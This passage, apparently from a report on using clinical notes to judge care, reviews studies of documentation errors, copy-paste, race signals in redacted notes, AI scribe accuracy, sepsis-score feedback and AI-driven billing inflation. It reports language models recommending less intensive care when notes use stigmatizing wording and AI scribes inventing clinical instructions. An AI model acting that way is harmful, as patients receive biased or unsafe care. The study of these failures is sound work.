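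In the chart reviews described earlier, a reviewer who finds no reason for a missing prescription also confirms the failure, even if the doctor had a good reason and never wrote it down. This may account for some of the 40% of missing statin prescriptions with no reason in the notes. Notes also contain false statements, which even a perfect reader would pass on.

### Recorded visits compared with their notes

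Researchers have to know what happened in a visit to find facts that nobody recorded. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues filmed 49 visits to 11 clinicians at primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Two reviewers compared each transcript with the clinician's note. The table shows the share of notes that included what came up in the visit. Psychosocial issues are matters such as not having enough food.

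| Who raised the issue | Biomedical | Psychosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 31% | 45% |
| Clinician | 49% | 92% |

Weiner and colleagues conclude that the notes omitted most of the issues patients raised, but their percentages appear to count notes that left out at least one issue. A note that covered four of a patient's five complaints would then count as incomplete, so the share of issues lost could be much smaller than those percentages.

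The difference between 45% and 92% is harder to explain away, since both figures are for psychosocial issues. Clinicians may miss such an issue when a patient only hints at it, or may think dealing with it is someone else's job. This matters for exceptions, because a patient who quit a drug over its cost or the bruises it caused may mention the reason only in passing.

Nearly half of the notes also contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. Weiner and colleagues suspect that templates are the cause, since they can fill a note with standard findings before anyone has checked them. Some of this information may still be true, because a doctor can examine a patient's ankles without saying anything.

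An earlier study they cite avoided part of this problem by sending actors with scripted illnesses to 36 physicians and secretly recording the visits. In 105 visits, the physicians left out 455 findings and recorded 181 false ones, or about four omissions and two false findings per visit. The veterans' clinicians knew about the cameras and may have taken more care than usual. There were only 11 of them, and 92% of the patients were men, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere.

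### Copied text

Doctors often write today's note by copying parts of yesterday's. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 60,127 daily notes written between 2017 and 2022 in one American intensive care unit, using a log that shows where each character came from. In notes by residents (doctors in training), the copied share rose from 42% to 56% over that period, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Templates supplied the rest.

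One reviewer checked the copied text in 173 resident notes against drug records, orders, test results and other doctors' recommendations. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and at least one in 86% of the notes.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 61% | The patient was on an antibiotic that the plan didn't mention |
| Contradiction | 28% | The note had a drug on hold, but the patient was still receiving it |
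| Outdated statement | 11% | The note had a drug stopping, but doctors had since restarted it |

The reviewer looked only at copied text, so the study can't show that copied text contains more errors than typed text. Outdated statements were the only type of error that became more common as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is perfect).

Copying also spreads errors from one author to another. In 46% of the notes, some of the text came from another author, and in 10% the whole physical examination was copied from another author. One resident's note included "no new imaging", carried forward from two days before, although the patient had had two X-ray studies in the previous 24 hours.

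A reader can easily mistake copied notes for independent confirmation. If three doctors independently record a past bleed, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If two of them copied the first, that chance is still one in ten. For example, all six passages that the San Diego system kept for a question could be copies of one outdated sentence.

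The reviewer could find these errors because the right answer was usually somewhere else in the record, often in a field. Software could make many of the same comparisons automatically. But when a refusal appears only in notes, there is nothing to check it against. If the invented patient changed her mind about warfarin, a sentence about her refusal could keep appearing in her notes until someone deleted it.

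### Race in redacted notes

Notes can also differ between groups of patients in ways that software detects but people miss. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted every explicit mention of race from nursing notes for about 58,000 Black and white patients at hospitals in Boston and New York, then trained models to predict each patient's race from the remaining text. The best model had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York (random guessing would score 0.5). When the researchers also removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC fell only to 0.73.

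Some of the words that predicted a patient's race were names of illnesses, such as sickle cell disease, that are more common in Black patients. More worryingly, "bruising", "reddened" and "pale" all predicted that a patient was white, although nurses should note these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues can't tell whether nurses were missing bruises on darker skin, but if they were, a model that searches notes for signs of bleeding would miss more of those signs in Black patients. In New York, the word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. Among married women in Boston, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients.

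The researchers also showed ten of the redacted notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model detects race better than physicians do, because the researchers had chosen four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so it did no better than the physicians on these ten. The survey does show that physicians found few clues to race in the notes, and they called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. A physician who reviewed a model's advice would therefore probably not notice if the advice depended on race.

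To test whether this could affect treatment, Adam and colleagues ran a simulation with real notes and invented decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 white adults and randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment. They biased the treatment decisions by race. In one version, 80% of eligible white patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received the treatment. They trained a model to predict the decision from the redacted notes and a field showing whether the patient had the condition.

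With a gap of 10 percentage points in the training data, the model recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients. With a gap of 30 points, the difference was nearly 10. The model reproduced about a third of the bias, probably because it could infer race only imperfectly.

The model was trained to predict biased decisions, and it could reproduce the bias because the notes contained information about race. A model given only the field for the condition would have treated both groups alike, since the condition was equally common in each and the field contained no such information. So when past decisions are biased, adding notes to the inputs can make a system less fair, even if it reads them perfectly.

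### Stigmatizing wording

Two notes can contain the same facts and still lead a model to different advice. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral descriptions of patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They made other versions by adding up to 21 pieces of stigmatizing language that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, without changing the vital signs or test results. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. Each version had 128 variants that differed in the patient's name, age, gender and, except in the sickle cell case, race.

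Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment options, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the most comprehensive. All nine moved toward less intensive care when the note's wording was stigmatizing. A single stigmatizing sentence was enough to change decisions, and more of them had a larger effect. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the effect somewhat. Having them first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less, perhaps because they did not recognize all of the loaded phrases.

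This could lead to different treatment for different groups, because earlier studies cited by Adam and colleagues found that Black patients' notes contain more stigmatizing language. But the two findings come from separate studies, and real notes rarely contain close to 21 stigmatizing phrases.

It's also hard to say how common the problem is. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 sections of clinic notes in California for 251 terms and found at least one in 24.0% of them. The most common was "control", which doctors routinely use when writing about blood pressure and diabetes, so the share with truly stigmatizing language must be lower.

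The word "refused" is on both teams' lists. A reader applying the anticoagulant rule should find any refusal, but the sentence that records it might also make a model more likely to offer the patient less care in other ways.

### How a better reader can widen a gap

When a fact has no field, software that uses only fields lacks it for everyone. Once a model starts reading notes, the software has the fact for some patients and not others, and the share can differ between groups. If staff write down a share *w* of all refusals, and the model finds a share *s* of those, the software catches

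*w* × *s*

of them. A better model raises *s* but can't change *w*. If *s* is the same for groups A and B, the gap between them is *s*(*w*ᴀ − *w*ʙ), which grows as the model improves.

Suppose each group has 200 patients without an anticoagulant, of whom 100 declined it and 100 were overlooked. Doctors wrote down 90 of the refusals in group A but only 60 in group B. A model finds 90% of the written refusals in both groups and never reports a refusal that didn't happen. The harms and benefits are the same as in the earlier break-even calculation, so the threshold is still 25% wrong flags.

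| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, fields only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct verdicts, with the model | 90.5% | 77% | 84% |
| Wrong flags, fields only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong flags, with the model | 16% | 32% | 24.5% |
| Value of acting on every remaining flag | +43 | −38 | +5 |

The model improves accuracy in both groups but leaves group B worse off, because the improvement in the average leads the hospital to act on the flags. Without the model, half of all flags were wrong, and the hospital had good reason not to act on them automatically. With it, the overall share of wrong flags falls to 24.5%, just under the threshold, and the hospital starts to act. Group A then gains the equivalent of 43 correct prescriptions, while group B loses the equivalent of 38.

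If the reader were perfect, with *s* at 100%, correct verdicts would rise to 95% in group A and 80% in group B, but the gap would widen from 13.5 points to 15. In group B, 40 of the remaining 140 flags, or 29%, would still be wrong. Checking the charts before acting wouldn't catch these errors because those 40 patients' refusals aren't recorded there, so someone would have to ask the patients.

The model's accuracy may also differ between groups, as in the earlier test where adding race or gender words changed some labels. If *s* were lower in group B too, that group's losses would be larger.

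### Notes drafted by AI scribes

AI scribes, which draft notes, could raise the share of facts that reach a note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial by Lukac and colleagues, assigned 238 physicians to use one of two commercial scribes or work as usual for two months. One scribe, Nabla, cut note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group. The other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no significant difference.

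Physicians in the trial rated how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, and the averages were 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, or about "occasionally". The trial did not count errors, and the ratings leave out any inaccuracies the physicians overlooked.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, checked 356 AI-generated drafts of notes on their own visits. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented material in 11.5%. In 5.3%, an error could have done serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin. The physician had not proposed aspirin, which could be dangerous for someone with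 a past bleed.

*One note in three* (2026) covers 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found omissions in a similar share, 15.4%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a confirmed failure, depending on the standard for what counts as an error. Rates look far lower when counted per sentence. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences that found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and invented content at 1.47%.

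Physicians are supposed to correct the drafts before signing. At Davis, they changed 9% of the words in the median draft and signed about 15% of drafts unchanged. Some of those may have needed no changes, but omissions are hard to notice.

Software also has trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of using a second language model to compare a scribe's note with the transcript. Given a flawed note and a correct version of it, the second model scored the flawed one lower 79% to 94% of the time when the scribe had added or altered something, but only 50% to 63% of the time when the scribe had left something out, where 50% is chance. A simpler check that made a single request to the model caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the others.

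### Longer notes and fewer codes

Scribes make notes longer in some settings and shorter in others. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports increases of 30 to 50 words per note in some cases. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency notes averaged about 11,000 characters without a scribe and were 690 characters shorter with one, after adjustment for differences between patients.

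The largest increase was in primary care. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual checkups in Massachusetts, matching patients on age, sex, race and past depression.

| Who drafted the note | Average length in characters | Visits with a depression code |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | 13,629 | 9% |
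| Human scribe | 16,252 | 12% |
| No scribe, same period | 7,932 | 12% |
| No scribe, previous year | 7,489 | 11% |

GPT-4o rated each note for psychiatric symptoms and rated those drafted by AI scribes highest. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the human scribes' notes were longer. Yet visits with an AI scribe were the least likely to result in a depression code, even though patients in all four groups had the same average score on a depression questionnaire. After adjustment for patients' backgrounds and past diagnoses, the odds of a depression code, an antidepressant or a psychiatric referral were 17% lower with an AI scribe than with no scribe in the same period.

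The study wasn't randomized, and clinicians who adopted scribes early may have differed from the rest. If the pattern is real, scribes could increase the share of facts recorded only in notes by adding symptoms to the text while clinicians enter fewer codes. The next section covers the opposite concern, that scribes lead to more billing codes.

### Whether scribes capture more of what patients raise

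Nobody seems to have repeated the veterans' comparison on notes written by AI scribes, separating what patients raised from what clinicians raised. The nearest evidence is mixed. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes, each pair written by a clinician and an AI scribe from the same visit. The scribe averaged 4.56 out of 5 on thoroughness, which includes documenting every issue that matters to the patient, and the clinicians averaged 3.94. The clinicians scored slightly higher on accuracy, 4.83 to 4.67.

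A larger test had the opposite result. According to UW Medicine, researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardized visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 people scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The AI notes scored lower in all five cases, and HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* reports that thoroughness was their weakest area. The results may differ because clinicians writing a note from a recording for a test can give it their full attention, while those in the smaller test's 18 pairs were seeing their own patients. If so, AI scribes may well capture more than doctors do when they are busy, but less than doctors could if they had time to be careful.

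Patients may also say more when a scribe is present. Physicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* felt that patients could express their concerns more freely because the doctor was no longer typing and trying to keep the conversation short.

An AI scribe leaves out what nobody says aloud, such as how a patient moves. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits to scribe drafts. Of these, 18.9% concerned medical history and 17.8% social circumstances. Some edits added details such as who the patient lived with.

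Clinicians may have to add refusals to the notes that scribes draft. In the California notes that Zhou and colleagues searched, which all began as scribe drafts, clinicians added "declined", "declines" or "refused" 996 times and removed them 272 times. Some of these words could refer to something else, such as declining kidney function, and clinicians may have been rewording refusals the scribe had already recorded. Still, the counts suggest that a hospital should check whether its scribe records refusals before relying on the notes to find them.

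Scribes may also work better for some patients than for others. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, warns that speech recognition errors may make notes less accurate, particularly for underrepresented groups of speakers. In the example with two groups, a scribe that recorded 95% of refusals in both would close the gap left by doctors' notes. If the scribe often misheard patients in group B, part of the gap would remain, and a hospital that looked only at the average across both groups would not detect it.

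## What happens when notes are scored

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure tends to become less accurate once people use it as a target. An exam grade, for example, is weaker evidence of what a student knows if the class spent the year practicing for that exam.

For a long time, most notes did not become targets because scoring them was too expensive. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that quality reporting takes one hospital more than 100,000 hours of staff time a year and costs over $5 million. For SEP-1, the sepsis measure described earlier, CMS asks their health system for only 20 cases a month. Doctors learn the result three or four months after the patient goes home, if at all, so they have little reason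 to write with the score in mind. A language model can score every case on the day of discharge.

Notes are also easier to adjust than many structured fields. A laboratory machine produces a potassium result, and the doctor has no say in it. But a doctor who withholds a drug also writes the explanation that will be used to judge that decision.

Suppose 100 patients are not taking an anticoagulant. Sixty have a valid reason, and doctors overlooked the other 40. The hospital then starts scoring notes, and doctors become much more careful to write down reasons, including some weak ones they think of afterward.

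| | Before scoring | After scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reasons that reach the notes | 30 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Overlooked patients whose notes give a reason | 2 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Written reasons that are valid | 94% | 74% |
| Patients judged correctly | 68 | 77 |
| Apparent failures | 68 | 23 |

The notes are now more complete and less trustworthy. More patients get the right verdict. But apparent failures fall by two thirds even though doctors overlooked the same 40 patients, and half of those patients no longer have a flag that might get them treated. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, the "provider discretion" entries that followed the atrial fibrillation alert described earlier may well have been true.

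### A trial of fast feedback on sepsis care

Boussina and colleagues tested the effect of giving doctors their scores quickly. Between December 2024 and July 2025, they randomly assigned 66 attending physicians at two San Diego emergency departments to a feedback group or a control group, with 33 in each. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored each sepsis case at discharge using a version of the hospital's earlier pilot system. Three experienced reviewers checked every case that fell under SEP-1 and made the final decision. The model and the reviewers agreed on 92% of cases.

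Physicians in the feedback group got a congratulatory email if their patient's care passed. If it failed, the email explained the reason and how to improve the care or the documentation. The director of the sepsis program sometimes phoned too. Control physicians got the same kind of feedback, but only when one of their cases was in the monthly sample for CMS.

The trial covered 301 patients. A few turned out to be outside the measure, so the first row of the table has smaller denominators.

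| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed SEP-1 | 82 of 117 (70.1%) | 145 of 175 (82.9%) |
| Missed the fluid step | 16 of 121 (13.2%) | 3 of 180 (1.7%) |
| Other missed steps, per 100 patients | 15.7 | 15.0 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Died within 30 days | 10.7% | 13.9% |

After adjustment for differences between physicians, feedback raised compliance by 13.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 23.4. Antibiotics, blood cultures and the other steps hardly changed overall, so nearly all of the improvement came from the fluid step. The differences in intensive-care admissions and deaths were not statistically significant.

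### Fluids given and reasons written

For the fluid step, patients with dangerously low blood pressure or similar signs should get at least 30 milliliters of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight. A physician can give less and still pass by documenting a reason, such as heart failure, kidney failure or a concern about fluid overload. Scores on this step can therefore improve either because physicians give more fluid or because they document more reasons for giving less.

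The trial also recorded how much fluid patients received. If everyone who failed the step received less than the full volume, then subtracting them from all the patients who received less gives the number of accepted reasons.

| Patients who qualified for fluids | Control group (57) | Feedback group (73) |
|---|---|---|
| Received the full volume | 38 (67%) | 54 (74%) |
| Received less, with an accepted reason | 3 (5%) | 16 (22%) |
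| Received less and failed the step | 16 (28%) | 3 (4%) |

On these figures, the share passing the fluid step rose by 24 percentage points, about 7 from giving more fluid and 17 from documented reasons for exemption. The 7-point rise could easily be due to chance (P = 0.36). Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that the higher compliance may reflect better documentation of appropriate exemptions rather than a change in treatment.

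The extra reasons could still be true. About a fifth of the control group had chronic heart failure and a fifth had chronic kidney disease, so 5% seems a low rate of exemptions. Control physicians probably had good reasons they never wrote down. If so, the feedback got real facts into the record, where the next doctor can use them. But both conditions were somewhat less common in the feedback group, which had four times the rate of exemptions. A reviewer could test whether the reasons were true by checking those 16 patients against evidence the treating doctor did not write for the score, such as earlier heart scans and kidney tests.

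### Better care, or different patients

It's also possible that care improved and the trial was too small to show it. By a standard calculation, confirming a rise from 67% to 74% in the share of patients getting the full volume would take about 600 patients who needed fluids in each group, but the trial had 57 and 73. Detecting a fall in deaths from 12% to 10% would take about 3,800 patients in each group. In Healthcare Innovation's *UCSD Researchers*, Gabriel Wardi, who directs the sepsis program, compares fast feedback to the statistics that professional athletes see almost immediately and use to change how they train. A meta-analysis cited by Boussina and colleagues offers some general support, finding that auditing professionals and telling them the results improves the desired practice by 6.2 percentage points on average.

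But even a much larger trial might find no effect on deaths, because passing SEP-1 may not save lives. Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed the research and found no moderate- or high-level evidence that it does. CMS nevertheless includes SEP-1 in a program that pays hospitals according to their scores, so a hospital can earn money from this improvement whether or not any patient benefits.

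The two groups may also have treated different kinds of patients. The feedback group had 180 patients and the control group had 121. A physician who rated Boussina and colleagues' trial for KT+, a McMaster University service, warned that the doctors knew which group they were in and that this could have influenced their choice of patients. Boussina and colleagues instead attribute the difference to uneven shifts and the unexpected departure of some physicians. Their numbers mostly support this explanation, because 30 feedback physicians had at least one eligible patient, compared with 23 controls, while the average number of patients per physician was similar, at 6.0 and 5.3.

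The groups could also differ in a less obvious way, because the trial identified patients by the diagnosis the physician entered for the visit. The physicians being scored therefore helped decide which patients counted. A physician who expects an email about every sepsis case might diagnose sepsis in milder cases, or avoid the label in a case that went badly. Billing staff later gave 91.7% of the patients a sepsis code, which suggests that most of the diagnoses were reasonable but doesn't rule out a difference between groups. Researchers could avoid the problem by identifying patients from vital signs, laboratory results and antibiotic orders instead of the physician's diagnosis.

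The final verdicts could be biased too. One of the three reviewers was the director who phoned physicians in the feedback group, so he probably knew whose cases he was judging. Reviewers who don't know which group each case came from would be better.

Better recording has the most support of these explanations, because the improvement was mostly in the one step that can be satisfied by writing a sentence in the notes. The trial can't show whether those sentences were accurate.

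### AI scribes and what doctors bill

SEP-1 affects a small part of a hospital's income, while billing affects nearly all of it. American insurers have long paid more for patients whose records describe more illness, so an AI scribe that drafts fuller notes can raise revenue even if no one intends it. Some vendors do intend it. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, quote one scribe company that advertises that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

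The most careful evidence comes from the University of California San Francisco. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) followed 1,565 physicians from January 2023 to April 2025, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. They compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among other physicians over the same weeks. They measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to set doctors' pay. Each week, adopters had 0.80 more visits and billed 1.81 more RVUs, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates.

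UCSF reports these increases as 5.8% for RVUs and 2.8% for visits. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients, which is not inflation, and the rest came from billing about 3% more per visit. The higher billing per visit could reflect more work, more complete coding or exaggeration, and Holmgren and colleagues leave the question open. Insurers did not deny more of the adopters' claims, but this is weak reassurance, because an insurer who sees only a claim and a well-written note may have no reason to object. Physicians also chose whether to adopt, so the adopters may have differed from the rest in ways the comparison missed.

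Other health systems report larger effects. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one system earned $1,004 more per provider each month, about four times the San Francisco figure. Dai and colleagues cite figures published by the scribe's vendor for Riverside Health in Virginia, where RVUs rose 11% and documented diagnoses that raise a patient's risk score rose 14% per visit.

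Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose at all six, by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 13 to 20 for new ones. At one system, the share reached 80% for new patients.

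It's hard to know how much of this scribes caused. Trilliant had no comparison group, and most of the study period came before scribes based on language models spread rapidly. The rules for choosing a visit's level also changed in 2021, to put less weight on documenting the history and examination and more on the difficulty of the decision or the time spent. Billing also rose elsewhere. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that the second-highest level for established patients went from 38.5% to 45.0% of physician office visits between 2018 and 2023. That rise is close to the smallest increases among the six systems, although it covers one level instead of two.

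Trilliant concludes that fraud is unlikely, since it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among physicians at unrelated systems. That seems right, but inflation doesn't require a conspiracy. If every system pays for software that finds billable detail, and keeps the software that finds the most, they will all move toward higher billing without coordinating.

### The $942 million estimate

In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover more than 100 million people, estimated that more complex coding of hospital stays had added $942 million to its members' costs. Niasse (2026) reports in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* that this is the increase over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023. It works out at less than $5 a year for each person covered. Niasse attributes $653 million of the increase to secondary diagnoses, which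 are conditions other than the main reason for the stay. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, coded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% and coded acid buildup by 33%.

The association's staff are more cautious than the headlines, which attributed the whole amount to AI. Its data chief says that multiple factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, told reporters that some of the change may be correct coding, though she thinks inflated coding is more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

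The association's first analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), shows the method behind such estimates most clearly. Hospitals receive a set payment for each stay, which is higher if the claim lists a complication or a second illness. The researchers calculated what stays in 2024–2025 would have cost if the share with such a listing had remained at its 2022–2023 level, and treated the difference as the cost of coding. The total therefore includes payments for any real increase in illness and for any real illness that hospitals used to leave off claims.

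Wennberg and colleagues also did not measure which hospitals used AI. They inferred its role from timing, which fits only partly. At the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8% in spring 2022 to 59.8% in early 2025. It was already 54.2% by the end of 2023, so more than half of the rise came before the years in which they place significant use of AI. They acknowledge that hospital coding was also growing more intense well before language models. A separate summary from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, compares one hospital before and after it announced a switch to AI. The hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7%, against 0.9% at other facilities in the state, but a single hospital may not be typical.

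### Anemia after childbirth

Wennberg and colleagues looked most closely at acute anemia from blood loss in women giving birth. Adding the code for this anemia can raise the payment for the hospital stay. Severe cases often need a blood transfusion, which appears on the claim. They compared hospitals where use of the code had grown by more than 30% with the other hospitals.

| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
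|---|---|---|
| Fast-growth hospitals, coded anemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growth hospitals, transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals, coded anemia | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals, transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the fast-growth hospitals, coded anemia tripled while transfusions rose by less than half a percentage point. If women had been bleeding more, transfusions should have risen much more. An aging population, which hospitals often mention, is also a poor explanation for such a fast change on maternity wards.

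The transfusion figures don't rule out fuller recording, though. Doctors probably always recorded the worst cases, so a more thorough reader would mostly add mild ones, and mild anemia usually needs no transfusion. The starting rates partly support fuller recording. Fast-growth hospitals began at about half the rate of the others, so the first four points of their increase may have been catching up. But their rate then rose another four points and ended 50% higher than the rate at the other hospitals, while the two groups' transfusion rates were almost the same.

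More direct evidence comes from one Blue Cross insurer's audit of maternity charts at a hospital system where the code had risen from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The insurer's reviewers, who included an obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of the coded cases met clinical criteria for the condition. So at most 4.7% of maternity stays in 2024 had a valid code, and about 19% had an invalid one. By the insurer's criteria, most of the growth was inflation, though the system may also have recorded real cases more fully, since 4.7% is more than 2.9%. The audit covered one of the most extreme systems in the country and the insurer had an interest in the result, so the figure can't be applied to hospitals in general.

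Whichever explanation is right, the code now means something different. The fast-growth hospitals had 20 transfusions per 100 coded cases in 2022 and 10 in 2025. A model trained on the older records would overestimate the risk for patients who are given the code now.

### What hospitals, vendors and insurers stand to gain

Hospitals and vendors reply that the old records were wrong. Vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). This is plausible given how many diagnoses are missing from the fields, and Dai and colleagues agree that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions. The American Hospital Association adds in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospital patients are sicker than they used to be, partly because simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics.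 It reports that a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. That measure is calculated from codes, so more intensive coding would also raise it.

The economist Christopher Whaley, quoted in Bot Mutiny, thinks many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but some don't change the patient's care. Higher payments are meant to cover extra work, so a diagnosis that adds no work doesn't justify one, even if it is true.

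Hospitals and insurers both have money at stake. Hospitals earn more from complex patients, and Wennberg and colleagues found a vendor promising a five-to-one return on its coding software. Insurers pay those bills and can use the estimates to argue for paying less. Their incentive is reversed in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers more for members with more diagnoses. The American Hospital Association cites a federal advisory body's estimate that such coding led to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans in 2025.

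Insurers have started to respond with software of their own. Dai and colleagues describe a Cigna policy, in force since October 2025, that automatically lowers many high-level visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the claim. The hospital association objects that such programs often cut payments without anyone reviewing the notes. A program that does this has the same flaw as the anticoagulant rule, because it can't distinguish a difficult visit from an exaggerated one using the claim alone. It also gives doctors a reason to write even longer notes.

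### Better tests for inflation

Hospitals could answer much of the insurers' argument with data they already have. Anemia is defined by a number from a blood test, and that number is recorded in a structured field. Comparing coded anemia cases with those results at a few hundred hospitals would show how common the audited system's problem is. Insurers generally can't do this from claims, which list the test but not its result.

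Another approach is to compare diagnoses that raise payment with ones that don't. Software that only records patients more fully should add both kinds, while software tuned to revenue should mostly add diagnoses that raise payment. None of these analyses does this. In the Massachusetts checkups described earlier, notes drafted by AI scribes contained more psychiatric symptoms, but the visits produced fewer depression codes, so richer notes don't always lead to more codes of every kind.

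Visits that use a scribe are sometimes recorded. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, which would catch a diagnosis nobody discussed. But a condition found in a laboratory result may never be mentioned aloud, so its absence from the audio would not prove inflation. Hospitals could also introduce scribes in a random order and compare both the codes and the treatments, so that differences between volunteers and everyone else would not bias the results.

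Medicare's recent change to the homelessness codes offers another test, because it removed the extra payment without changing how many patients are homeless. If hospitals' software keeps coding homelessness at the same rate, that would support the vendors' claim that the software makes records more complete. A sharp fall would suggest that the software, or the people using it, had been coding homelessness to get the extra payment.

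## Ways to bring notes-only facts into the objective

### Asking doctors to code the exception

A doctor who withholds a drug knows the reason at the time, so the most direct fix is to have the doctor record it in a structured field as well as in the note. The system can then judge the patient's case correctly from the start, without having to interpret the note.

*Implementation of EHR-Based Strategies to Improve Outpatient CAD Care* (2012) describes an attempt at four primary-care practices near Chicago, using four drug measures for patients with coronary artery disease. In July 2008, the practices added a reminder that appeared when a patient seemed to need one of the drugs. Physicians could order the drug or enter an exception, which was either a medical reason not to prescribe it or the patient's refusal. The reminder was only a yellow tab at the side of the screen, and scores barely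 changed. From September 2009, physicians also received monthly lists of their patients who had neither the drug nor an exception. That fall, the medical group announced that 1.5% of physicians' pay would depend on quality scores, including scores on these four measures.

| Drug | Typical score before the reminders | Score in March 2011 | What increased after the reports began |
|---|---|---|---|
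| Aspirin or another antiplatelet | 79% | 99.7% | Prescriptions and exceptions |
| Statin | 85% | 91.1% | Exceptions only |
| Beta-blocker after a heart attack | 77% | 86.8% | Exceptions only |
| ACE inhibitor or ARB after a heart attack | 67% | 78.9% | Exceptions only |

For three of the four drugs, the scores rose because physicians recorded more exceptions. A panel of three physicians reviewed 166 medical exceptions for patients who were not getting the drug and judged 145 (87%) appropriate, so most of the new entries were real reasons that had been missing from the fields, rather than attempts to game the scores. The panel did not review refusals, and it told physicians when it found their exceptions inappropriate, which may have discouraged weak ones. The study had no control group, and nobody read the charts of patients who still had neither a drug nor an exception.

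This design takes doctors' time and tries their patience, and it fails when the menu lacks their reasons. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert about blood pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. It appeared when doctors opened the chart, and they had to respond before going on. They overrode it 60% of the time. The menu of reasons had no entry for a refusal or a past reaction, so doctors typed comments such as "Pt refuses" and "angioedema to ACE!" (a dangerous swelling) into a text box, which left those reasons in free text again. The alert also seems to have led to four mistaken prescriptions, including one that a patient noticed on her own medication list.

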